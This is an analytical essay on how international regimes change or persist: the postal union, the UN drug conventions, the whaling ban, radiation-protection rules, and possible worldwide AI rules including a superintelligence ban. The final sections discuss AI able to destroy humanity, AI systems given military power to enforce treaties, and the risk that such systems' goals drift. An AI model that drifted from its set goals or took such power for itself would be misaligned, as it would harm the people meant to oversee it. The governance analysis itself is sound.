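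The agreement came just over 11 months after the notice, but it reformed the regime rather than replacing it. The union kept its principle that member countries form a single territory for the exchange of mail, and changed who decides one of the prices. The new rules were less uniform than the old ones.

The threat was credible because the United States received so much mail and could have arranged deliveries directly with other countries. Carrying it out would have been unpleasant for the Americans too. Election officials worried about ballots from soldiers and citizens abroad, and the Postal Service would have had to negotiate with one country after another. The same threat would have been much less convincing from many smaller countries, which had less to offer in such negotiations.

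### What the changes have in common

A powerful state helped bring about nearly all of these changes. Britain's departure broke up the gold standard, and American pressure contributed to three others. The exception was Intelsat's revision in 1973, which went against the United States but happened because it had committed in advance to reopening the terms.

States also had an alternative to move to, though its form varied. Countries still on gold could watch others recover without it. GATT members had a finished treaty ready to sign. Intelsat's customers could buy the same service elsewhere. The postal union had the weakest alternative, a set of bilateral deals that nobody had yet made, and it changed the least.

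*Explaining Institutional Change* compares international institutions to firms and argues that some policy areas leave room for several competing institutions while others tend to produce only one. An institution has to adjust quickly to changes in its members' interests and power if they can go elsewhere. Otherwise, the members who benefit from the existing arrangement can hold on to it. The International Monetary Fund, which has few rivals, fits this argument. European governments resisted giving up votes there for years before agreeing to a large shift in 2010, when several of them needed its loans.

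Some alternatives to past regimes came from outside them. Spain's floating currency was outside the gold standard, and the cables that competed with Intelsat belonged to other operators. A regime that covered the whole world would have no such outsiders. But members can build an alternative themselves if enough of them want the same thing, as GATT's parties did when they created the WTO. The gold standard suggests that members can also leave without an alternative if the old rules are doing enough damage.

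All four cases ended in change, which makes them poor evidence about what causes it. If powerful states also backed nine out of ten failed attempts at reform, we would learn almost nothing from finding that they backed these changes. The cases also can't show how often regimes that need replacing are not replaced. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes the same criticism of research on durable organisations, which looks for what helped them survive without checking whether the organisations that failed had it too.

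The United States got much less from its campaign against the WTO's Appellate Body than from its threat to leave the postal union. It won a postal reform in under a year, but by the start of 2026 it had blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for more than eight years without any reform being agreed. In the postal dispute, it had a specific demand and a date on which it would leave, and the other members could satisfy it by letting countries charge different fees. It set no deadline at the WTO, whose members can't each have a different appeal court.

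## Why have some criticised global regimes lasted?

The UN drug conventions, the ban on commercial whaling and the international approach to radiation protection have all survived decades of criticism. The main rules on drugs and whaling are in treaties, but those on radiation come mostly from an independent group of experts, whose advice governments have written into their own laws.

### The UN drug conventions

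The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 restricts opium, coca, cannabis and drugs made from them to medical and scientific uses. A second convention, in 1971, extended controls to synthetic drugs such as LSD, and a third, in 1988, required states to make trafficking a crime. Nearly every state has joined all three.

The first two conventions sort substances into schedules, which determine how strictly states must control them. The World Health Organization (WHO) reviews a substance and makes a recommendation, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, votes on it. The 1961 convention requires a simple majority of those voting, while the 1971 convention requires two-thirds of the Commission's members, or 36 votes. The Commission regularly adds new drugs to the schedules. WHO (2026) reported in April that the Commission had followed its advice to control three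 more.

Changing the text of the 1961 convention is much harder. An amendment takes effect automatically only if no party rejects it within 18 months. If even one party rejects it, the UN's Economic and Social Council has to decide whether to call a conference.

Bolivia has tried almost every route to changing how the 1961 convention treats coca leaf. The convention required states to end the chewing of the leaf within 25 years, although Andean peoples had used it for thousands of years. The leaf contains between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent cocaine, and Jelsma (2026), in *The World Health Organization coca review*, compares its effect to that of coffee. In 2009, Bolivia proposed deleting the rule on chewing. Fewer than 20 governments objected, but that was enough to stop the amendment. Bolivia then left the convention at the start of 2012 and applied to rejoin with a reservation, a statement that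 it did not accept part of the treaty, so that Bolivians could go on using the leaf. Blocking the reservation would have required a third of the parties, more than 60, to object within a year, and only 15 did. Bolivia was a party again by February 2013.

So the minority that could stop a change for everyone was far too small to stop an exception for one state. But the exception covers only Bolivia's territory, and a Bolivian company still can't sell coca tea to most of the world. In June 2023, Bolivia therefore asked the WHO to review the coca leaf's place in Schedule I, which also contains cocaine. According to WOLA, an advocacy group for human rights in Latin America, the WHO hired four academic teams, who spent more than a year reviewing the scientific literature and found no evidence that the leaf is harmful. A separate expert committee met in October 2025, and the WHO decided to keep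 the listing.

Jelsma and WOLA both think the decision ignored the evidence. But the convention also lets the WHO recommend controlling a substance because it can be converted into a more dangerous one, and coca leaf is the raw material of cocaine. Even if coca tea is harmless, legal coca farms could make cocaine easier to produce, though they might make little difference because traffickers already get plenty of coca from illegal farms.

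Cannabis reformers had slightly more success. In December 2020, the Commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, the strictest list, which also contains heroin. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. Hungary voted against, breaking an agreed EU position. *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes Over Development* (2026) reports that Hungary disavowed that vote six years later, under a new government, at a meeting in Vienna. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so the convention still forbids states to permit its recreational use.

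Some countries have legalised cannabis while remaining parties to the UN drug conventions. Uruguay did so in 2013 and Canada in 2018. Canada's foreign minister admitted beforehand that legalisation would put the country in breach of the conventions. Germany legalised possession and home growing in 2024, and nearly half of American states allow sales to adults.

The usual case against the conventions is that drug markets have kept growing under them. AFP's *Global drug trade shifts towards deadly synthetic substances* (2026) reports a UN warning about expanding markets for methamphetamine, cocaine and cannabis, and about the spread of powerful synthetic opioids. This growth is limited evidence against the conventions, because drug use might have grown faster without them and almost no country has been outside them to compare, though cannabis legalisation now provides some comparisons. Critics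 also object to how enforcement affects people. At the Vienna meeting, a UN expert on policing described how surveillance, arrests and imprisonment disproportionately affect people of African descent.

In the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the conventions, credits them with reducing the social and economic harm of illegal drugs. INCB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) makes the narrower and more convincing claim that monitoring keeps controlled medicines from leaking out of legal trade, though it concedes that access to affordable pain relief remains very unequal. The conventions prohibit recreational drugs and also provide for supervision of the morphine trade. Most critics object to the prohibition, but a state that left the 1961 convention would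 also leave the system that supervises the morphine trade.

Reform has become a little easier to discuss. The Commission used to adopt resolutions by consensus, so one determined government could block them, but it now votes more often. The International Drug Policy Consortium, a network of groups that favour reform, expects this to shift power from governments that threaten a veto to those that propose resolutions (*Progress amidst uncertainty*, 2026). In 2025, the Commission voted to set up an independent panel to review how states carry out the conventions. The vote was 30 to 3, with 18 abstentions, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Towards a Fit-for-Purpose International Drug Control System*.

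The Commission chooses ten of the panel's 19 experts, the UN Secretary-General five, the Narcotics Control Board three and the WHO one, according to ECOSOC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs*. The panel was still inviting evidence in September 2026 and is due to make recommendations in 2027, before a wider review in 2029. IDPC's *CND Expert Panel invites contributions to independent review of UN drug policy* (2026) describes its mandate as strengthening implementation of the conventions, which makes it awkward for the panel to propose rewriting them. The Commission also has a poor record with such advice. IDPC (2025) describes two earlier expert groups whose calls for a more coherent UN approach to drugs had no effect. The new experts serve in their personal capacity, unlike the 13 members of the second group, who were mostly counterparts of the diplomats already running the process. In December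 2026, the Commission confirmed the Colombian jurist Rodrigo Uprimny as a replacement member, which pleased reformers.

### The ban on commercial whaling

A 1946 treaty created the International Whaling Commission, which now has 89 member governments. The treaty's schedule contains the catch limits, and changing it takes three-quarters of the votes. In 1982, the Commission voted to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The treaty exempts governments from a change if they object by the deadline, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) records objections from Japan, Peru, Norway and the Soviet Union. Japan later withdrew its objection, but Norway did not and still hunts whales commercially.

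Iceland had not objected to the whaling ban, so the ban applied to it. It left the Commission in 1992 and later applied to return with a reservation to the ban, much as Bolivia would do with coca. The Commission at first refused to recognise the reservation, then accepted it in October 2002 by 19 votes to 18. Iceland resumed commercial whaling four years later.

Japan continued to hunt under an exception for scientific research, killing hundreds of whales in the Antarctic and the North Pacific. It left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters, according to eNCA's *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru*. Only members can use the research exception, so Japan's departure also ended its Antarctic hunt, a benefit to conservationists even though they had opposed the exit.

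The whaling countries have a reasonable complaint. The 1946 treaty was meant to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. The 1982 decision to pause commercial whaling called for a scientific assessment by 1990, after which the Commission would consider new catch limits. Its scientists then devised a cautious method for calculating those limits. The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never used it to allow a commercial hunt. Some populations, such as the minke whales of the North Atlantic, could probably withstand a small hunt. From Iceland's or Norway's point of view, a pause for research has become a permanent ban, even though the treaty's purpose was never amended.

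But most members no longer share that purpose. Many of their citizens think it is wrong to kill whales for profit, however many whales there are. Krasner argues that a regime changes when its principles change. By that test, the members replaced a regime for managing whaling with one for protecting whales, without a new treaty. The ban has served the new purpose rather well. Jennifer D. (2026), in *IWC70 Hobart 2026*, counts more than 45,000 whales killed since 1986 and calls the ban leaky, but in the early 1960s whalers killed more than that in a single year.

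The three-quarters rule may have kept the whaling ban in place in 2006. Members voted 33 to 32 that year for a declaration that the ban was "no longer necessary", according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, but lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. By 2024, however, a resolution supporting the ban passed by 37 to 12, according to *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, from the campaign group EIA. On those numbers, the ban would survive even if a simple majority could lift it. The rule has lately been more of an obstacle to opponents of whaling. They have sought a sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the 1990s, and Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports that they again fell short of the majority they needed.

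At the same meeting in October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a discussion of the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led back to commercial hunting. The proposal never reached a vote. Grenada, which had not sponsored it, withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). Members can still change the rules when they agree. In 2024, they extended the quotas for Indigenous hunters by six years, and NOAA's *U.S. sees progress at International Whaling Commission meeting* notes that they did so by consensus.

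### Radiation protection

Studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed that a large dose of radiation raises a person's risk of cancer. Regulators extend that result to small doses using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the added risk is proportional to the dose down to zero. The usual round figure for fatal cancer is about 5 per cent per sievert, so 10 millisieverts would add a risk of 1 in 2,000.

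Researchers can't easily check this. If 100,000 people each receive 10 millisieverts, the model predicts 50 extra deaths. But about a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, or 20,000 in a group that size, and chance alone typically moves that total up or down by about 126. Even if researchers knew the normal death rate exactly, they would need about 2.6 million people before the predicted effect was twice the size of the random variation. Differences in smoking and diet between groups can also easily hide such a small effect or produce a false one.

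If every dose carries some risk, it makes sense to reduce doses even when they are below the legal limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommended in 1959 that exposures be "as low as practicable". It later softened this to "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. If a $1 million shield would spare a plant's workers 100 millisieverts in total, it would prevent 0.005 deaths under the model, at a cost of $200 million per death prevented. On a sensible reading of "reasonably", the plant would not install the shield.

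The experts have no power over governments, but their advice reached most of the world through the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency and through national and EU law. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety also includes the ALARA principle. A reader of Hanson's suggested, in a note added to *The World Forager Elite*, that the few countries able to use a new technology set its first standards, and cautious regulators elsewhere then hesitate to defy them. This explanation fits nuclear power well.

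Countries have never followed the advice uniformly. In 1990 the experts cut their recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept 50. It later considered moving closer to the experts' 2007 recommendations, but gave up in 2016 after most commenters doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, claiming that they "lack sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported. The NRC published the resulting proposal on 15 July 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) calls it the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991. Comments closed at the end of August, and the NRC expected to finish within months. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott,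 2026) reports that the Energy Department, which regulates its own sites, had already stopped using ALARA.

The NRC did only part of what the order invited it to do. It would delete ALARA but keep a linear model, because it found no alternative that scientists agreed on and regulators could use. It also considered basing its rules on a dose below which radiation is harmless. The analysis it cites concludes that any such threshold could be no higher than 10 millisieverts. The present limit for workers is five times that, so a rule that kept their doses below the threshold would have to be much stricter.

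The NRC's proposal would replace ALARA with specified precautions that operators must take as doses rise towards the limit. The NRC's chairman said the limits themselves were not changing, but the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if they stayed within limits over several years, and let companies apply for higher limits for the public in individual cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC is loosening protections while confirming the science behind them.

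The NRC defended ALARA as recently as 2021, when it rejected three petitions to drop the linear model. It said then that operators only had to make reasonable efforts. It now says that, in practice, people expect operators to use any available way of reducing doses. As evidence, it notes that plants are generally willing to pay far more to avoid a given dose than the value set in its own guidance. This is a plausible example of rot, because the burden grew while the text stayed the same. But an order from the president prompted the NRC to act, and the evidence about low doses had not changed much in five years.

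#### How much does ALARA add to the cost of nuclear power?

The NRC estimates that its proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year. American reactors produce about 780 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, at a cost of roughly $30 per megawatt-hour. Even if the reactors received all the savings, that cost would fall by only about one cent. If these savings are the full cost of ALARA, it adds very little to the price of nuclear power.

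Critics would reply that the estimate measures the wrong thing, because it mostly covers existing plants and leaves out reactors that nobody built. Existing plants have already paid for their shielding and, under the proposal, can keep their current programmes. The engineer Jack Devanney argues that "reasonable" has no fixed upper limit, so whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, regulators can ask for more protection until the cost advantage is gone.

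This could happen, but it can't fully explain why American reactors are so expensive. South Korea accepts the same principles and has built reactors for a fraction of the recent American cost. It built similar designs repeatedly with experienced crews, while American builders often changed designs during construction. Some of those changes were responses to new safety rules, but only rules about routine doses, not those about accidents, depend on ALARA. The burden probably varies a lot with how each regulator applies the principle. If so, a country could fix most of the problem without leaving the international consensus.

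#### Have other countries followed?

No other government appears to have removed ALARA from its rules. Britain has come closest to the American criticism. In November 2025, a government taskforce complained that British regulators applied a similar principle too cautiously, but it wanted the principle applied more proportionately, not abolished. EU members could not drop the principle on their own because an EU directive requires it. Other regulators may also want to see how the American change works before copying it, though its effect on costs would become clear much sooner than any effect on cancer rates.

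### Lock-in or disagreement?

The three regimes look quite different once we separate what the treaties require, what states do and what people believe.

| Regime | Treaty text | Practice | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Hard to amend | Most states prohibit recreational use, but some openly allow cannabis | Governments disagree about whether prohibition is right |
| Whaling | Three-quarters of votes can lift the ban | A few countries hunt commercially | Most members oppose commercial whaling |
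| Radiation | A short treaty duty, with detailed but mostly non-binding standards | Most states apply ALARA, while the United States is removing it | Experts mostly accept the linear model for setting rules, but disagree about how much caution it justifies |

Of these regimes, the whaling ban is the least likely to have lasted because of lock-in. It persists because most members of the International Whaling Commission want it, and those that oppose it have found ways around it. Members disagree about whether whales are a resource to hunt or animals to protect, and a better negotiating procedure wouldn't settle that.

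The drug conventions are harder to classify. Governments that believe in prohibition would not see legalisation as a gain, so the survival of the whole regime isn't lock-in as defined here. But members could let each state set its own cannabis policy and keep the common controls on trafficking and medicines. Supporters of prohibition could still ban cannabis at home. If little legal cannabis leaked across borders, almost every member might be at least as well off, and the failure to adopt such a rule would be lock-in. But governments resisting reform would have a real interest to protect if a lot leaked. The case for lock-in is clearest for coca leaf, because chewing it in Bolivia does hardly any harm to countries such as Sweden or Japan.

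The linear model of radiation risk survives mainly because nobody has agreed on a better one, so it isn't locked in. The way regulators apply ALARA may well have decayed, but the American proposal shows that a government can change this by itself without a vote, and the treaty has not stopped the proposal. Other governments are keeping ALARA because they still think it is prudent, or because they don't want to be the first to be blamed for a cancer.

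### When the text stays and practice moves on

States have partly stopped applying the rules of all these regimes without changing the texts. One advantage is that Canada could legalise cannabis without waiting for Russia to agree or for a treaty conference to succeed, and other governments can study the results. Another is that the controls on morphine stayed in place.

Hollowing out is much less satisfactory for anyone who has to rely on the law. Suppose a government in the licensing regime stops enforcing the rules but stays in the treaty. A firm can build an unlicensed installation for 100 units and earn 12 a year for 20 years, or 240 ignoring interest. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a later government will resume enforcement and close the installation, expected earnings fall to about 95, so the firm won't build it. The government has stopped punishing the activity but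 doesn't get the investment that changing the rules would bring. The risk reduces earnings less for short-lived projects, so hollowing out favours firms that can make their money quickly.

Thailand removed cannabis from its list of narcotics in 2022, and thousands of shops opened. In June 2025, the government restricted sales to customers with a prescription. Its reasons were mostly domestic, but any government that wants to reverse legalisation can justify doing so by citing a treaty that still prohibits recreational use.

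The old text also continues to govern dealings between states. Canada and Uruguay both allow recreational cannabis, yet a Canadian grower can't lawfully export it to Uruguay, because both countries have promised to limit the trade to medicine and science. The old duties remain binding even when they are widely ignored. Millions of people were still chewing coca when the deadline for ending the practice passed in 1989, but Bolivia thought the rule mattered enough to leave the convention over it in 2011.

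Officials who want to comply may not know what the conventions still require. IDPC's *CND independent expert panel civil society consultations* (2026) listed unclear guidance on the treaties among the subjects to be raised at the October 2026 hearings of the expert panel on drugs. A cautious government may then obey the strictest reading while a bolder one does as it likes, so the ambiguity mostly burdens governments that take the treaties seriously.

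Japan's legal position on whaling is similarly unclear. In World Animal News' *Denied Protection Again*, a campaigner insists that Japan's departure from the Whaling Commission did not end its international obligations. The UN's law of the sea requires states to work through the appropriate international organisations to conserve whales. Japan still attends the Commission as an observer, and lawyers disagree about whether that meets the requirement.

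The American radiation proposal shows how a government can depart from a principle while denying that it has done so. The Convention on Nuclear Safety still includes the principle that radiation doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC argues that its new precautions satisfy the convention because they achieve what ALARA originally meant, and that anyone who complies with its rules is by definition keeping doses reasonably low. That may be a fair reading, since the convention lets states decide what is reasonable. But if each government can define the word for itself, a foreign regulator reviewing an American reactor design can no longer assume that ALARA means the same thing in both countries. The designer may have to show again in every market that doses are reasonably low, which common standards are supposed to make unnecessary.

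Hollowing out a regime can also weaken the demand for reform. Canada already has the cannabis policy it wanted, so it has little reason to spend years on an amendment that would mostly help others. Norway can hunt whales whether or not the ban ends. Bolivia, by contrast, kept pressing for change after 2013, partly because its reservation gave it only half of what it wanted and its farmers still had no buyers abroad.

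## Would a worldwide AI regime be harder to leave?

As of December 2026, no binding worldwide regime for artificial intelligence exists. Governments have passed national and regional laws, and companies have made voluntary promises. Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks regulation, counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in one year. Its organisers complain in ProMarket that governments agree on broad goals at summits but do little to align their rules.

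The United States has a patchwork of state AI laws and no general federal one. On 29 September, the heads of its largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that this "morally binding" accord gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

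In September, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but asked for practical solutions. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) think much depends on who becomes the next UN Secretary-General (*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) want urgent work on international rules (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*). In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, proposes placing the most advanced AI under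 limits that outsiders could verify and audit.

Countries look unlikely to fully harmonise their AI rules for now. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects countries with similar interests to form clubs and wider agreements to struggle because interests differ and the stakes are high. United Nations University also considers a single global regulator unlikely and proposes making different national systems work together instead. A worldwide deal would have to overcome the US-China split described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). These forecasts are reasonable for ordinary rules, but an AI disaster could change what governments are willing to sign.

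The European Union has already had to revise its main AI law. The AI Act of 2024 was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from 2 August 2026. After months of negotiation, the EU postponed these duties until December 2027, according to the Observer. An opinion piece from the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi-backed foundation that runs investment conferences, stresses the law's burden on start-ups. It adds that OpenEvidence, an American medical AI company, recently withdrew from the EU and Britain, citing regulatory risk.

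OpenEvidence's departure probably didn't cause the postponement, and the technical standards that firms needed in order to comply were also late. But European officials could see competitors abroad operating without these duties, and firms could threaten to leave. If the AI Act had applied worldwide, OpenEvidence could not have avoided it by leaving Europe.

### A ban with nowhere outside it

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, raises this problem for the most drastic rule under discussion, a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. If states enforced the ban tightly, development could not continue anywhere, and the ban might harden into permanent relinquishment. (Bostrom's earlier work on technologies that could destroy civilisation gave reasons for wanting rules without gaps.)

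Japan's history with guns is a rough parallel. Japan almost completely suppressed them while it was isolated, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention in their essay for Forethought. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm, presumably because it feared the well-equipped outsiders. If the whole world had given up guns, no such fleet would have come.

Bostrom compares a worldwide ban with two narrower kinds of pause. A leading company could slow down alone to take extra precautions. Its pause could hardly become permanent because it would end when a competitor caught up, but it would also be short, since Bostrom thinks the leader is only a few months ahead. A national moratorium could last longer, and could last too long. Bostrom thinks that is less likely if officials impose it for practical reasons than if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the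 whole idea of superintelligence. An exemption for national security could also push the work into secret military programmes.

An international ban with good inspections might avoid those programmes, but it is the option most likely to become permanent, and its enforcement system could drift towards global tyranny. If enforcement were weak, the least co-operative states would carry on while the others stopped. A more modest agreement might avoid some of these problems. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

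Bostrom suggests that people might keep a ban they intended to lift because of a form of procrastination. People give far more weight to what happens now than to what happens later, so a swimmer who has decided to go in may still balk at the cold water. Suppose a council gives everything after this year half weight, and lifting the ban would bring 10 units of immediate harm from risk and disruption, followed by 15 units of benefit. If the council considers lifting the ban this year, it weighs 10 units of harm against 7.5 of benefit, so it waits. If it considers lifting the ban next year, it weighs 5 units of harm against 7.5 of benefit, so it plans to do that. A year later it faces the same choice and postpones again.

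Endless delay can also happen even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, it may always suit them to wait a few decades. By then, others with the same interests will have taken their place. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries about a single dominant power, or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

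Supporters of a pause reply that governments would lift it once they agreed that superintelligence was safe or worth the risk. That is a fair answer to the claim that a ban must be permanent, but if lifting it required every state's consent, a single objector could keep it in place. Supporters can also accept some risk that the ban would become permanent, because a permanent ban would still be better than no ban if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

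### What a treaty might contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Parties would promise not to build superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They would also have to prevent work that materially advances towards it, because nobody knows how close it is safe to get.

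Developers train an AI model by running calculations on specialised chips. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, but people could still use existing models.

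Scher and colleagues intend the halt to end eventually, though perhaps not for decades. They leave the exact conditions open, but suggest that states might first want researchers to build a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other possible conditions include a consensus that alignment methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

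An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Its decisions would require consensus, and proposals without it would lapse. The council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties, which could only make recommendations. A technical body could urgently adjust the thresholds for 30 days, but either council member could veto the change. Review conferences would take place every three years.

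This arrangement resembles Scharpf's joint-decision trap, though only two members would hold vetoes at first. If each council member backed lifting the ban with probability 0.8, independently of the others, two members would both back it 64 per cent of the time. Ten members would all back it only 11 per cent of the time. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may demand seats before they join, so the ban could become harder to lift as the regime grew.

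The treaty would have unlimited duration. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula that older arms treaties also use. During the notice period, it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would therefore lose the equipment it presumably wanted to use after leaving, whereas a state that left the Energy Charter Treaty had to wait up to 20 years for the full benefit of leaving.

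States that never joined would be treated much like those that left. Members would deny them AI chips and could impose sanctions. If there was credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its facilities, and other parties would promise not to retaliate. A departing state might therefore have to fear an air strike, whereas a state that left alone in the earlier example of shared rules kept 31 units out of 100.

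These terms would be far more intimidating for Brazil than for the United States or China. Either of those two leading countries could expel the inspectors and start training, and few governments would bomb a nuclear power to stop it. The states whose departure would destroy the regime could therefore leave it most easily. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make leaving harder for these states, but did not include them in the draft. Each side could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences.

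Existing arms treaties give some idea of how long such an arrangement might last. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody has amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and which its parties extended indefinitely in 1995. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew and built its own despite sanctions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking the treaty. So the texts are hard to change, but determined states have often escaped the rules. A ban on superintelligence would have to do better, because a single escape could be catastrophic. Preventing escapes would also make the ban harder to leave if it turned out to be a mistake.

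### Would states want to resume?

There is good reason to doubt that a ban on AI development would last for ever, because the incentives to resume would be enormous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint because safety research takes time. He argues that if AI development would otherwise kill or disempower everyone, refusing to slow down means accepting that outcome. But he doubts that states could sustain a ban for decades, and thinks giving up superintelligence permanently would be a serious mistake and impossible in practice.

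Carlsmith denies that a race between countries must be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent.

Suppose the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50 and a shared world at 75. If both hold back, it can expect 67.5. Racing alone would bring only 50, so it has no reason to break the agreement. If the rival races, holding back brings 20, while racing too brings 35 if each is equally likely to win. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Restraint is easier to maintain in this kind of game, called a stag hunt, than in a prisoner's dilemma.

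But progress on safety could undermine the agreement. Suppose research cut the risk of extinction from 50 to 30 per cent if one country raced, and from 60 to 40 per cent if both did, while the risk under mutual restraint stayed at 10 per cent. Racing alone would now bring an expected payoff of 70, more than the 67.5 from mutual restraint. Each country would gain by racing whatever the other did, but if both raced, each could expect only 50. The ban would collapse too early, while racing still carried at least a 30 per cent risk of extinction.

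Better methods would also weaken a ban that covered only chips and large training runs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year. If that continued for three years, a single H100 could do more than 16 H100s can now, and monitoring large clusters would no longer be enough.

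That is why they would also restrict research. But checking that nobody is quietly improving algorithms might require surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than tracking chips. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world, but he is much less sure about the years after that.

A different problem could make the ban last too long. Carlsmith wants any regime to be capable of "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it is safe enough. Within a country, a regulator can do this much as aviation authorities certify aircraft they don't build. An AI company would show its evidence to officials who have no stake in the race. Rival powers can't easily find such officials. If American developers had to show their methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would assume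 that China would get them. Countries might therefore agree to a ban without agreeing on how anyone could get permission to resume development.

Carlsmith also worries that enforcing restraint might require a single global AI project or one country with overwhelming military strength, and that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. He still thinks restraint is worth serious effort, but warns that very strict conditions for lifting it, such as a formal proof of safety, could be a mistake. Waiting is also risky, because pandemics and nuclear war remain possible in the meantime.

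### Treaties enforced by AI

The discussion of existing treaties so far assumes that people enforce them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. States that disagree about much else could design AI systems to carry out a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it. Each state could then rely on the others' promises without trusting their future leaders.

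In his own essay for Forethought, MacAskill explains how two countries might do this. Both would build the treaty into all their military and law-enforcement AI, and each would inspect the other's systems to confirm it. The inspections would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has today. The countries could also store copies of the original system in many places and consult a fresh one whenever they suspected the versions in use had drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, to interpret the American constitution.

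States have escaped treaty obligations in the past by ignoring parts of the drug conventions or giving the whaling treaty a new purpose. An AI system that held every party to a treaty's original meaning could prevent both, even after nearly every government had changed its mind. But the parties could also instruct the system to enforce an end date or obey a future vote, so AI enforcement would not have to make the treaty permanent.

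Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are mostly discussing what would be feasible, not what is likely, and admit they can't rule out every way in which an AI system's goals might drift. Their argument depends on the technology working, and existing treaties provide no evidence on whether it would. The argument also doesn't apply directly to the draft ban, which aims to stop AI development before anyone builds AGI capable of automating AI research, so states that kept the ban would probably never have the systems that could make it permanent.

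MacAskill also suggests that lock-in could happen gradually. The leaders of a world government might secure their position for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". An AI regime's governing body might do something similar by using its first years to gain control of chip production and its next years to weaken everyone able to challenge it.

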